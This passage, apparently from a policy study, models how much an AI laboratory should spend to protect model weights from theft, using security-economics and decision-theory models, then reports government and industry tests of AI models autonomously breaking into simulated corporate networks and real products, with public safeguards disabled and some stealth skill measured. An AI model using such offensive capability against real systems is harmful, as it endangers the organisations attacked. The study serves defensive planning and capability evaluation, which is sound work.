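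| *α* | Best budget | Remaining chance of theft | Budget plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $61 million | 7% | $131 million |
| 0.01 | $124 million | 22% | $347 million |
| 0.001 | Nothing | 50% | $500 million |

As *α* falls, the best budget doubles to a peak of $125 million at *α* = 0.008, then drops to zero at *α* = 0.002. At *α* = 0.001, the first dollar spent saves only 50 cents, so this kind of protection is no longer worth buying, even though the laboratory still has a 50% chance of losing $1 billion.

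A different kind of protection may be worth buying. A physical cap on outgoing data, for example, depends much less on the thief's skill than a software filter does. If the cap had an *α* of 0.05 even against the strongest attacker, the laboratory should spend $80 million on it, which would cut the risk to 10 per cent.

A stronger attacker may also find more ways in, which raises *v*. Under the first formula, a higher *v* always increases the best budget. With *α* at 0.1, for example, the budget rises from $61 million to $90 million when *v* goes from 50 to 100 per cent. Gordon and Loeb's second formula, *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1), can give the opposite result, because it makes very vulnerable information extremely expensive to protect. In one of their examples, a firm with $400,000 at stake should spend nothing if *v* is below about 10 per cent or above about 70 per cent. They mention the news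 that a company is trying to sell one of its units, which so many people could leak that watching them all costs too much. Algorithmic know-how may be just as hard to contain.

It is unclear whether either formula suits an AI laboratory. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson sees no reason to assume that the formulas describe any real system.

### The 37 per cent rule and its exceptions

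Under both formulas, the best budget never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37 per cent. For the laboratory above, with an expected loss of $500 million, that limit is $184 million. Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, and Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, independently extended the rule to any protection that is "log-convex", meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

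To prove this, let *z* be the best budget and *R* the expected loss that remains after spending it. The last dollar spent removes one dollar of loss, or a share 1/*R* of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least that share of the loss remaining at the time, so the original expected loss was at least *R* × *e*^(*z*/*R*). The budget is therefore at most (*z*/*R*) × *e*^(−*z*/*R*) of the original loss, which is never more than 1/*e*.

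Lelarge shows that the condition holds, at least approximately, when layers of protection fail independently and the firm buys the best-value layers first. But it can fail when an attacker searches for gaps. Suppose a building has ten unlocked doors and a thief will always find any door left unlocked. The risk stays the same until all ten are locked, when it falls to zero. If the ten locks cost $450 million and prevent an expected loss of $500 million, the owner should buy them all, spending 90 per cent of the expected loss.

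Willemson also found mathematical counterexamples in which the best budget can approach 50 per cent of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's own assumptions, and 100 per cent if one technical condition is relaxed. Kjell Hausken had already found examples above the 37 per cent limit, some of them using protections that do little until spending passes a certain point, but Willemson notes that those examples depart much further from the original model.

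Gordon and Loeb also warned that the rule applies only if the firm already has basic security in place, so that new spending carries no large fixed cost. Most of the cost of an isolated datacenter is fixed, and a half-built one is of little use. They excluded catastrophic losses and national assets as well. Their model assumes a firm that considers only the average outcome, but a firm that could be ruined would pay extra to avoid the risk. A frontier laboratory therefore can't treat 37 per cent as a ceiling.

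The model also covers only one period, so it can't show how early to order a protection that takes years to build. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that come in clusters.

### Attackers who can keep trying

In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) adapted a Cold War model of weapons deployment to include an attacker who reacts to the defence, unlike Gordon and Loeb's. This attacker sees how good the protection is, pays for each attempt, and makes as many attempts as the prize justifies.

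This can make a sensible-looking budget nearly worthless. Suppose the laboratory's weights are also worth $1,000 million to the attacker, and each attempt costs $10 million, RAND's rough upper limit for a standard operation by a leading state. With the $61 million budget from the first table, each attempt has a 7 per cent chance of success. The attacker's best response is to make about 27 attempts, which together have an 86 per cent chance of success. Without any extra protection, about six attempts would have been enough, so the laboratory's spending has mostly increased the number of attempts.

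Spending much more can make the attacker give up. If *c* is the cost of an attempt and *G* is the attacker's gain, no attempt is worthwhile once its chance of success falls to 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*), which is roughly *c*/*G* when *c* is much smaller than *G*. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of lowering the chance of success that far the "price of deterrence". The next table applies their model to the same laboratory, with *α* = 0.1.

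| Cost of one attempt | Chance of success at which the attacker gives up | Price of deterrence | Laboratory's best budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 9.5% | $43 million | $43 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $493 million | $493 million |
| $1 million | 0.1% | $5 billion | Nothing |

Cheaper attempts have much the same effect as weaker protection. As attempts get cheaper, the defender's best budget rises steeply, then drops to zero once deterrence would cost more than the weights are worth, because spending less than that would only lead to more attempts. Ebel and Mitra found that a defender's best choice is always to spend enough to deter the attacker, to spend a smaller amount, or to spend nothing. They also found that a small change in the starting vulnerability can change which of these is best.

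It also never pays for an attacker to spend more than 37 per cent of the prize's value. An operation with the largest budget RAND considers, $1 billion, would therefore make economic sense only for a prize worth at least $2.7 billion. A state might spend more for military reasons, or to deny the model to a rival.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, reaches a similar result by comparing each side's costs with its benefits. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If AI reverses that comparison, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can.

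These results probably overstate how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Ebel and Mitra treat each attempt as independent, but copies of one AI model are likely to fail in similar ways. They also assume the defender learns nothing from a failed attack, whereas a real security team may notice it and fix the weakness.

### Losses that fall on other people

A theft could harm people other than the laboratory's owners. Economists call this an externality, and it gives a firm a reason to spend less on security than would be best for everyone. Suppose the laboratory bears only a tenth of the $1,000 million loss. At an *α* of 0.1, the best budget for the laboratory falls from $61 million to $12 million, and the chance of theft rises from 7 to 22 per cent. The laboratory spends $49 million less on security, but the total expected loss from theft grows by $153 million.

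A stronger attacker makes this conflict worse, because private budgets could collapse when the public most wants them to grow. At an *α* of 0.01, the best budget for society is $124 million, but a laboratory that bears a tenth of the loss would do best to spend nothing. Protection stops being worthwhile for the laboratory once *α* falls to 0.02, ten times the level at which it stops being worthwhile for society.

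In Nevo's example, a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, and the developer bears almost none of the loss because its peacetime profits don't suffer. IAPS likewise expects private firms to underinvest because a breach also harms national security and competitors. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) calls the general problem "rational underinvestment".

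Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* attributes insecurity to perverse incentives at least as much as to poor technology. His *Economics* chapter in *Security Engineering* gives the example of the encryption that protects online payments. Its designers left users to judge whether a website's certificate was trustworthy, which exposed them to fraud. A rival system would have required banks to issue certificates to their customers, but this cost too much.

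Competition also discourages investment in security. Anderson describes Microsoft's philosophy in the 1990s as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it rational in a race to dominate a market. Nevo argues that American AI companies are in a similar position, since a company that invests heavily in security falls behind unless its rivals do the same.

Customers can't easily reward careful firms, because they can't see how much a firm spends on security. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada model, this alone makes firms spend too little. A regulator can correct this by setting minimum spending or by making firms liable for their clients' losses. Liability may be less effective for stolen weights, because the losses could exceed everything the laboratory owns and the victims might be unable to trace the harm to the theft.

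### When the weakest link decides

Several organisations may hold the same secret. Varian distinguishes cases where security depends on everyone's total effort, on the best single effort, or on the weakest one. An example of the weakest-effort case is a flood wall that ten families build, each responsible for one section. Water comes in over the lowest section, however high the others are.

Model weights can have the same problem. Suppose a laboratory would spend $100 million to protect them, but a contractor that holds a copy has little to lose and spends only $5 million. A thief will target the contractor, which wastes much of the laboratory's money. Varian shows that in such cases the party with the least to gain from security, relative to its costs, sets the level of security for everybody. The laboratory might do better to pay for the contractor's security or to take back the copy.

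The structure also affects which legal rules work. Varian finds that when security depends on total effort, a court can get the right result by making the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply pay the others' losses. In the weakest-link case, liability without regard to fault is generally not enough, and the court has to set a standard of care and charge only those who fall below it. That is an argument for common security standards across laboratories, cloud companies and suppliers.

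A single organisation can contain more than one of these structures. Anderson points out that one careless programmer can introduce a flaw, while the search for flaws benefits from everyone's effort. Software companies are therefore better off hiring more testers and fewer, better programmers. The same reasoning would favour using many AI agents to look for flaws but restricting which of them may change critical code.

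### Published costs and missing ones

It is hard to put real figures into these models. On the cost of defence, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". That figure appears to cover whole datacenters, so the added cost of security could be much lower. IAPS says that including security from the outset is cheaper than adding it later.

Nobody seems to have published a well-founded estimate of the loss from stolen weights. The available figures mostly describe what weights cost to make. IAPS puts the investment behind a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Gekker and colleagues put it in the billions. But the owner still has a working copy after a theft, so the loss comes from lost sales, a shorter lead over rivals and whatever the thief does with the model. Together these could be much less or much more than the cost of training.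 Ebel and Mitra cite an IBM estimate that the average commercial data breach cost $4.24 million in 2021, but that average is little help with an asset this unusual.

Suppose the extra security for an SL5 site costs $10 billion. A company that counts only its own losses should buy it only if it would reduce those losses by more than $10 billion on average, which is unlikely if the site protects a single model that cost a few billion to make. The main reasons to build such sites are therefore to prevent losses to the public or to protect many models at once. Nevo proposes that the government own the sites and run them with private partners, after testing the design in small pilot sites that run models but don't train them.

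The cost of attacks is also uncertain. Anderson reports that an unknown flaw in a platform such as the iPhone can sell for $1 million or more. Anthropic's model found each of its two published cryptographic weaknesses for about $100,000, though neither gave an attacker a way into a working system. Both figures are for finding a new method, but Ebel and Mitra's model requires as an input the cost of repeated attempts against a defended laboratory. Once attackers have a method, they may be able to repeat it for little more than the price of computing time.

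Some of these gaps matter less than others. In the first worked example, with *α* at 0.1, a tenfold increase in the loss, from $1 billion to $10 billion, raises the best budget by a factor of about three and a half, from $61 million to $214 million. Overestimating how much protection the spending buys can be a worse mistake. If *α* turned out to be 0.001, spending $61 million would reduce the expected loss by only about $29 million.

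## Decision models: choosing protection when the attacker's strength is unknown

The best budget in Gordon and Loeb's model depends on how strong the attacker is, which a laboratory usually doesn't know. It can estimate how likely each kind of attacker is and choose the protection with the lowest average cost, counting both spending and losses from attacks. If it doesn't trust its estimates, it can choose the protection that it would regret least in the worst case, once it learned the attacker's strength. It can also put off part of the decision until it knows more.

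### Weighing each attacker by its odds

A hypothetical laboratory would lose $100 million from a successful attack. It can buy basic protection for $1 million, medium for $5 million or high for $15 million. The table adds the price of protection to the expected loss, in millions of dollars. For example, medium protection fails against a state one time in five, so its total cost is $5 million plus 20 per cent of $100 million, or $25 million.

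| Protection | Criminal | State | Stronger than any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (price 1) | 6 | 61 | 91 |
| Medium (price 5) | 6 | 25 | 75 |
| High (price 15) | 16 | 20 | 55 |

The laboratory can reject basic protection without knowing how likely each attacker is, because medium protection costs the same against a criminal and less against the other two attackers. Decision theorists call an option like this dominated. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus that people should discard dominated options, but no agreement on how to choose among the rest.

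The most widely discussed method is to minimise the expected cost. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of facing attacker *s*, and *C*(*c*, *s*) is the total cost of protection *c* against that attacker, then

expected cost of *c* = sum over all attackers of *p*(*s*) × *C*(*c*, *s*)

| Odds of criminal / state / stronger | Basic | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 25 / 5 per cent | 24.0 | 14.2 | 19.0 |
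| 40 / 30 / 30 per cent | 48.0 | 32.4 | 28.9 |

Medium protection is cheapest if the laboratory mostly expects criminals, and high protection is cheapest if it puts the chance of facing the strongest attacker at 30 per cent. Compared with medium, high protection costs 10 more against a criminal but saves 5 against a state and 20 against the strongest attacker. It is therefore cheaper on average when the chance of a state plus twice the chance of the strongest attacker exceeds two thirds. If the chance of a state is 25 per cent, high protection becomes cheaper when the chance of the strongest attacker reaches about 21 per cent. Two managers who put that chance at 5 and 15 per cent should both buy medium protection, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

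### Estimating what attackers will do

Nobody has records of attacks by attackers that don't exist yet, so any probabilities assigned to them are partly guesses. Dominitz and Manski use the term "incredible certitude" for strong beliefs that lack a credible foundation, and they apply this criticism to statisticians who assign probabilities to assumptions about missing data with little basis for choosing those probabilities. A laboratory has a similar problem when it assigns a 5 per cent chance to an unseen attacker.

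Adversarial risk analysis breaks this guess into smaller ones that are easier to examine. In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019), the defender works through the attacker's decision. The defender picks a set of protections, simulates many possible attackers with different aims and beliefs, and finds the attack that would serve each one best given the protections it can see. The defender then uses the share of simulated attackers who choose an attack as that attack's probability. The defender repeats this for every affordable set of protections and buys the best. The paper's example is a document-management firm with 60 staff, whose competitor might flood its website with traffic to win its customers.

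The method matters because attackers respond to the defence. Suppose an attack costs a state 9, and the example laboratory thinks its model is equally likely to be worth 10, 40 or 100 to that state. Basic protection lets the state succeed 60 per cent of the time, so it expects to gain 6, 24 or 60 and attacks in the two cases where the gain exceeds 9. Medium protection reduces the gains to 2, 8 and 20, so the state attacks in only one case. High protection reduces them to 5 at most, so it never attacks. The laboratory's total cost against a state is now 41 with basic protection, about 12 with medium and 15 with high, which makes medium the cheapest choice. The laboratory would have missed this if it had assumed that the state always attacks.

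Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, separate three things the defender doesn't know: how an attack will turn out, what the attacker wants and what resources it has, and how the attacker reasons. The third may be especially hard to judge when the attacker is an AI system, because experiments on how people reason about opponents are little help in predicting one. Those experiments suggest that people rarely think more than two steps ahead about what an opponent expects them to do, except in highly structured games such as chess.

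Security games are an older way to model attackers who adapt. They usually assume that each side knows the other's aims and responds as well as it can. For example, an owner might have two sites but only one inspection team. An attack on an uninspected site would lose the owner 100 at the larger site and 50 at the smaller. If the team always inspects the larger site, the attacker goes to the smaller one and the owner loses 50. If the team picks a site at random each day, choosing the larger two thirds of the time, the expected loss is about 33 whichever site the attacker chooses. Randomizing works for guards and inspections if the attacker can't find out the day's choice, but it doesn't work for walls and other defenses that can't be moved each day.

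Banks and colleagues complain that game theory tends to produce "pessimistic and expensive solutions", because real opponents are often less ruthless and calculating than the theory assumes. They also point out that attackers conceal their aims. An AI attacker that can compare thousands of plans may be closer to the calculating opponent the theory assumes, but the laboratory still has to guess what the people directing the AI want.

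### Choosing the smallest regret

A laboratory that doesn't trust any odds can compare regrets instead. The regret of a protection is how much more it costs than the best choice against the same attacker:

regret of *c* against *s* = *C*(*c*, *s*) − the lowest total cost of any protection against *s*

The laboratory then chooses the protection whose largest regret is smallest.

| Protection | Criminal | State | Stronger than any state | Worst regret |
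|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 41 | 36 | 41 |
| Medium | 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| High | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

High protection is the better choice even if the laboratory can't estimate how likely each type of attacker is. If only criminals attack, the laboratory will have wasted 10, whereas medium protection could end up costing it 20 more than necessary.

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) explains why someone who believes in probabilities might still use this rule. Their own odds can be too vague to act on, while the worst regret is a definite figure. If that figure is small enough, they can accept it and stop arguing about the odds.

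Savage preferred the regret rule to a more pessimistic one associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, which minimises the worst total loss. In his example, a man suspects that his ladder is defective. Buying a new ladder is a loss of 1, a fall would be a loss of 10, and using a sound ladder would be a gain of 1. Under the pessimistic rule, he throws the ladder away whatever any test shows. If a test is wrong 5 per cent of the time, following it leads to an average loss of 1.45 when the ladder is defective, compared with a certain loss of 1 from throwing the ladder away. Under the regret rule he follows the test, because its worst regret is 0.45, while throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2. A laboratory that used the pessimistic rule might likewise ignore good evidence that its attackers were weak.

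The pessimistic rule can also give absurd budgets. Under this rule, the invented laboratory would pay 54 for perfect protection, even if it were almost certain to face only criminals, because high protection could cost 55 in the worst case. But if the laboratory also considered an attacker that no available protection could stop, its total costs against that attacker would be 101 with basic protection, 105 with medium and 115 with high. The pessimistic rule would then favour basic protection, because any further spending would be wasted in the worst case. Under the regret rule, the laboratory would still choose high protection, with a worst regret of 14. Climate economists have run into similar trouble. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) calls choices based on the worst outcome "often too conservative" and describes minimising regret as an alternative.

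The regret rule doesn't put a fixed limit on spending either. The laboratory would pay up to 30.5 for perfect protection. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 100, it would pay up to 215, however unlikely the strongest attacker was. The rule doesn't use probabilities, even when people have good reason to believe them. Savage imagined an even-money bet in the 1950s that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Anyone sensible would have bet against it, but under the regret rule they should have tossed a coin to choose a side.

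The list of attackers therefore strongly affects the budget. Dominitz and Manski warn against leaving out realistic possibilities, but also against including so many that credible information no longer affects the decision. A laboratory should be able to give a reason for each attacker it lists, even if it can't give a probability.

Adding a protection that the laboratory would not choose can also change which one it does choose. Suppose protection A has a total cost of 10 against a criminal and 40 against a state, while B costs 22 and 30. A has a worst regret of 10 and B of 12, so the laboratory picks A. A supplier then offers C, which costs 60 against a criminal and 20 against a state. The laboratory would not choose C, because its regret against a criminal is 50. But adding C raises A's worst regret to 20 and leaves B's at 12, so the laboratory switches to B. Savage credits this objection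 to Herman Chernoff, compares the switch to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys duck instead of chicken, and concludes that minimizing the worst regret is at best a rule of thumb.

A third approach, robust decision making, is to look for choices that do reasonably well across many possible futures. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study from 2003, proposes using computers to compare near-term choices across a wide range of futures. Analysts can vary both the odds and how well each protection works. In the invented example, high protection fails against the strongest attacker 40 per cent of the time, and it remains the best choice under the regret rule only if that figure is below 50 per cent. The laboratory should therefore check that estimate before it spends the extra 10.

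### Buying early only what cannot be bought late

The discussion so far has assumed that the laboratory chooses its protection only once, but in practice it can buy some now and more later. Economists call the right to make an investment later a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, summarises the usual advice that a firm should spend money it can't recover only if it expects more than a bare profit, because waiting brings information. It also relays a warning that waiting counts as an option only if the firm will be able to act later, its losses in the meantime are limited, and it still has a meaningful decision to make.

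Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn applied this idea to security and proposed that firms hold back part of the budget until a breach shows what they need. *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2017) explains that this strategy assumes the first incident won't be catastrophic. A shop that loses a day's sales can learn from the attack and buy better protection, but a laboratory whose best model is stolen can't make it secret again, so it needs to act on signs that attackers are getting stronger before any of them succeeds.

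Whether the laboratory can safely wait to add a protection depends on how long it takes to put in place. A manager can withdraw an employee's access in minutes and hire more guards within weeks or months. A secure building takes much longer. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for walls, floor and ceiling that form a continuous barrier, no windows unless safety codes require them, and radio shielding planned into the construction. Adding these features to a working datacenter could mean rebuilding it around the machines. Secure chips and staff-vetting programmes also take a long time to arrange.

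This is the case for buying in advance only the protection that the laboratory couldn't add in time later. Suppose high protection costs 10 more than medium protection, with 4 going to the building and chips and 6 to staff and access rules. The laboratory could buy medium protection now, along with the building and chips, which take longer to put in place. That would cost 9, and it would keep the other 6 in reserve. If only criminals appear, its total cost is 10. If a stronger attacker is coming, the laboratory spends the reserve in time and pays the same as if it had bought high protection at the start.

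| Protection | Worst regret | Expected cost at 70 / 25 / 5 | Expected cost at 40 / 30 / 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 20 | 14.2 | 32.4 |
| High | 10 | 19.0 | 28.9 |
| Medium, with slow parts bought early | 4 | 14.8 | 26.5 |

Buying the parts of high protection that take a long time to put in place early costs slightly more than medium protection when strong attackers are unlikely, and less than either alternative when they are likely. The laboratory gets most of the benefit of high protection without having to determine how likely strong attackers are.

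These figures assume that the warning always comes in time. If it comes too late, the laboratory has paid 9 and still has only medium protection, so its total cost is 29 against a state and 79 against the strongest attacker. Under the regret rule, this plan beats buying high protection outright only if the warning comes in time in more than 58 per cent of cases. If the laboratory instead minimises expected cost at odds of 40/30/30, the threshold is 76 per cent. The SL5 draft's plan to activate full protection within six months carries the same risk of a late warning.

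RAND's study uses "signposts" to mean observations that should prompt planners to change strategy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest signposts for AI, such as a system that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. They recommend planning for plausible and serious scenarios instead of arguing over exact probabilities. Forecasts are an unreliable basis for choosing a construction date, since the experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two large surveys.

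A signpost is useful only if it appears early enough for the laboratory to finish its defenses before the attacker arrives. Mosca's inequality sets a similar requirement for encryption. If the remaining work takes a year, a test that detects dangerous skills three months ahead gives too little warning. The laboratory can look for an earlier sign or do more of the work in advance.

### Reducing the loss

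Some security spending makes an attack less harmful without making it less likely. Rios Insua and colleagues give the example of a fire detector, which limits the damage from a fire but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the invented laboratory could pay 5 to halve its loss from any attack. Adding this to medium protection would give total costs of 10.5 against a criminal, 20 against a state and 45 against the strongest attacker. High protection alone would give totals of 16, 20 and 55, which is the same against the state and worse against the other two. Halving the loss saves the most when the other protections fail, so it is attractive to an owner who may have underestimated the attacker.

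A laboratory can limit the damage from one break-in by keeping fewer models and secrets in the same place. Deleting spare copies of a model also helps, though mainly by leaving fewer places to steal it from. Detection reduces the loss when theft is slow. At the cap of 100 kilobits per second discussed earlier, a thief discovered after 30 days would have about 3 per cent of a one-terabyte model. Detection does much less to protect a short training secret, and a strong attacker may be able to switch off the alarms.

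Recovery works best against sabotage and destruction. A clean, verified copy lets a laboratory replace a model that someone has tampered with, but no backup can undo a theft. Rios Insua and colleagues include recovery in the original budget, as a second move the defender makes after the attack. They also include insurance, with premiums that fall as protection improves. Insurance can compensate the laboratory but doesn't stop a thief from using the model against other people.

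The most drastic way to reduce the loss is not to build or run a model until its protection is ready. This is equivalent to buying perfect protection for that model at the price of the income lost while waiting. On the figures above, the laboratory should wait if that costs less than 14.2 at odds of 70/25/5, or less than 28.9 at odds of 40/30/30. Under the regret rule the limit is 30.5. These limits cover only the laboratory's own loss, and would be higher if the laboratory also counted harm to the public. They would be lower if a rival built a similar model in the meantime and protected it poorly, because waiting would then prevent less harm.

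A short suspension can also be worthwhile for an AI model already in use. In the decision model by Chronopoulos and colleagues, greater uncertainty about the cost of attacks gives a firm more reason to stop work temporarily and install better protection.

Waiting is usually more useful before a dangerous model exists. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development that give safety researchers time to learn. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start reduces accumulated risk by 0.117 on the study's scale, but after about 16 months a further pause does more harm than good. By then the existing model is dangerous, and there is little future risk left for new knowledge to prevent. The study is about safety research rather than theft, but the timing of a pause also matters for security, because a laboratory that postpones training has no new weights to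 guard. If it trains the model and then shelves it, it must still protect the weights.

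## Controlled tests: how strong AI attackers are and how fast they improve

A laboratory that plans to add protection as attackers improve needs a way to measure how capable they are. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking skills of leading AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in one of AISI's simulated company networks in all 12 attempts, without human help.

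AISI uses two kinds of test. In an isolated challenge, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, then retrieve a hidden piece of text to prove it succeeded. In a cyber range, the model must carry out a whole attack across many machines in a simulated network. AISI also uses the isolated challenges to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need.

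### Zero Energy

The network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, Zero Energy, is AISI's hardest range so far. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems, so it resembles an AI laboratory more closely than most test networks do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network has stronger security than an earlier range and that nobody deliberately planted a way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design.

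*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took five months. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

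A model with a 78 per cent chance of success per attempt would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty, so twelve straight successes don't prove that a model never fails. But the attempts were cheap enough to repeat. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

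These prices are far below those in the earlier examples of attackers who keep trying. With a $1 billion prize, the attacker in Ebel and Mitra's model gives up once the chance of success falls below 1 per cent if each attempt costs $10 million, but only below about one in six million if each costs $168. No laboratory could reasonably expect to push the odds that low. A real attack would cost more than running the AI model, because somebody has to obtain a model without safeguards and prepare the operation. Even so, a laboratory shouldn't count on attackers running out of money. It needs to make failed attempts set attackers back in other ways, for example by detecting the attempts and closing the route they used.

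Zero Energy did not test that kind of defence. Zorz reports that its machines ran software that blocks some attacks automatically, but no person or AI system was there to respond to an alarm. AISI had turned off the safeguards that restrict the public versions of the models, as well as a set of built-in Windows protections that worked badly on the simulated machines. The machines' software updates dated from before September 2026. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or outdated equipment. Some of these differences made the test easier than a real attack, but the lack of outdated equipment and careless users probably made it harder.

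A mistake in setting up the network also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. This may have helped the stronger models a great deal, but it doesn't explain the result by itself, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never succeeded. Real networks contain mistakes too, and these results suggest that a model can now turn one into a complete break-in for a few hundred dollars.

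### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Eight months earlier, the best models often failed against much weaker networks. A range called The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company with about 20 machines and no active defenders. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

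The same version could not finish Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck among the ordinary computers, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

| Range | Model | Result reported | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
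| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
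| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure small improvements. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, the later one would still have come out this far ahead on The Last Ones by chance nearly one time in five. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes chance a less likely explanation. The improvement came from further work on the same model, so a laboratory that tests its defences only when a company announces a new model could miss an improvement like this.

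A high score on a weakly defended range is also a poor predictor of how a model will do on a better defended one. In AISI's July results, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any other model on The Last Ones, a weakly defended range, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which is better defended. Even so, good security practice was not enough against the next generation of models.

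### Real products and hardened targets

Tests on simulated networks don't show whether models can hack real products whose makers are trying to keep attackers out. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, worked with OpenAI to test this with GPT-6 Astra. Its FrontierCyber test uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days in widely used products. The table gives success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

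| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real products, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels are predictions and are not always accurate. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The last figure is the most encouraging for defenders. The newer model was much better at breaking in but hardly any better at staying hidden, so money spent on detection may stay useful longer than money spent on removing flaws. This conclusion is tentative because there are only 22 short tasks, and only some of them concern detection.

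Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's results and with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber risk. OpenAI gives that rating to models that can either produce working zero-day attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results support the rating.

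Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "hardened". Zero Energy followed many recommended practices but lacked a security team and some standard protections. Irregular's toughest targets are evidently harder to attack, at least for GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory can't tell from either result which of these targets its own systems resemble. To find out, it has to run the models against its systems or a faithful copy of them.

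### Doubling times and a three-year building

AISI mainly uses the time horizon to measure the pace of improvement. In one example from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80 per cent time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date to estimate how long the horizon takes to double.

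In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, and in May AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Software engineering data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI models' abilities, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

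If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Suppose models can reliably complete one-hour attack tasks when a laboratory starts constructing a secure building that will take 36 months to finish.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 36 months | Task length when the building opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times | About 3 working days |
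| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 202 times | About 5 working weeks |

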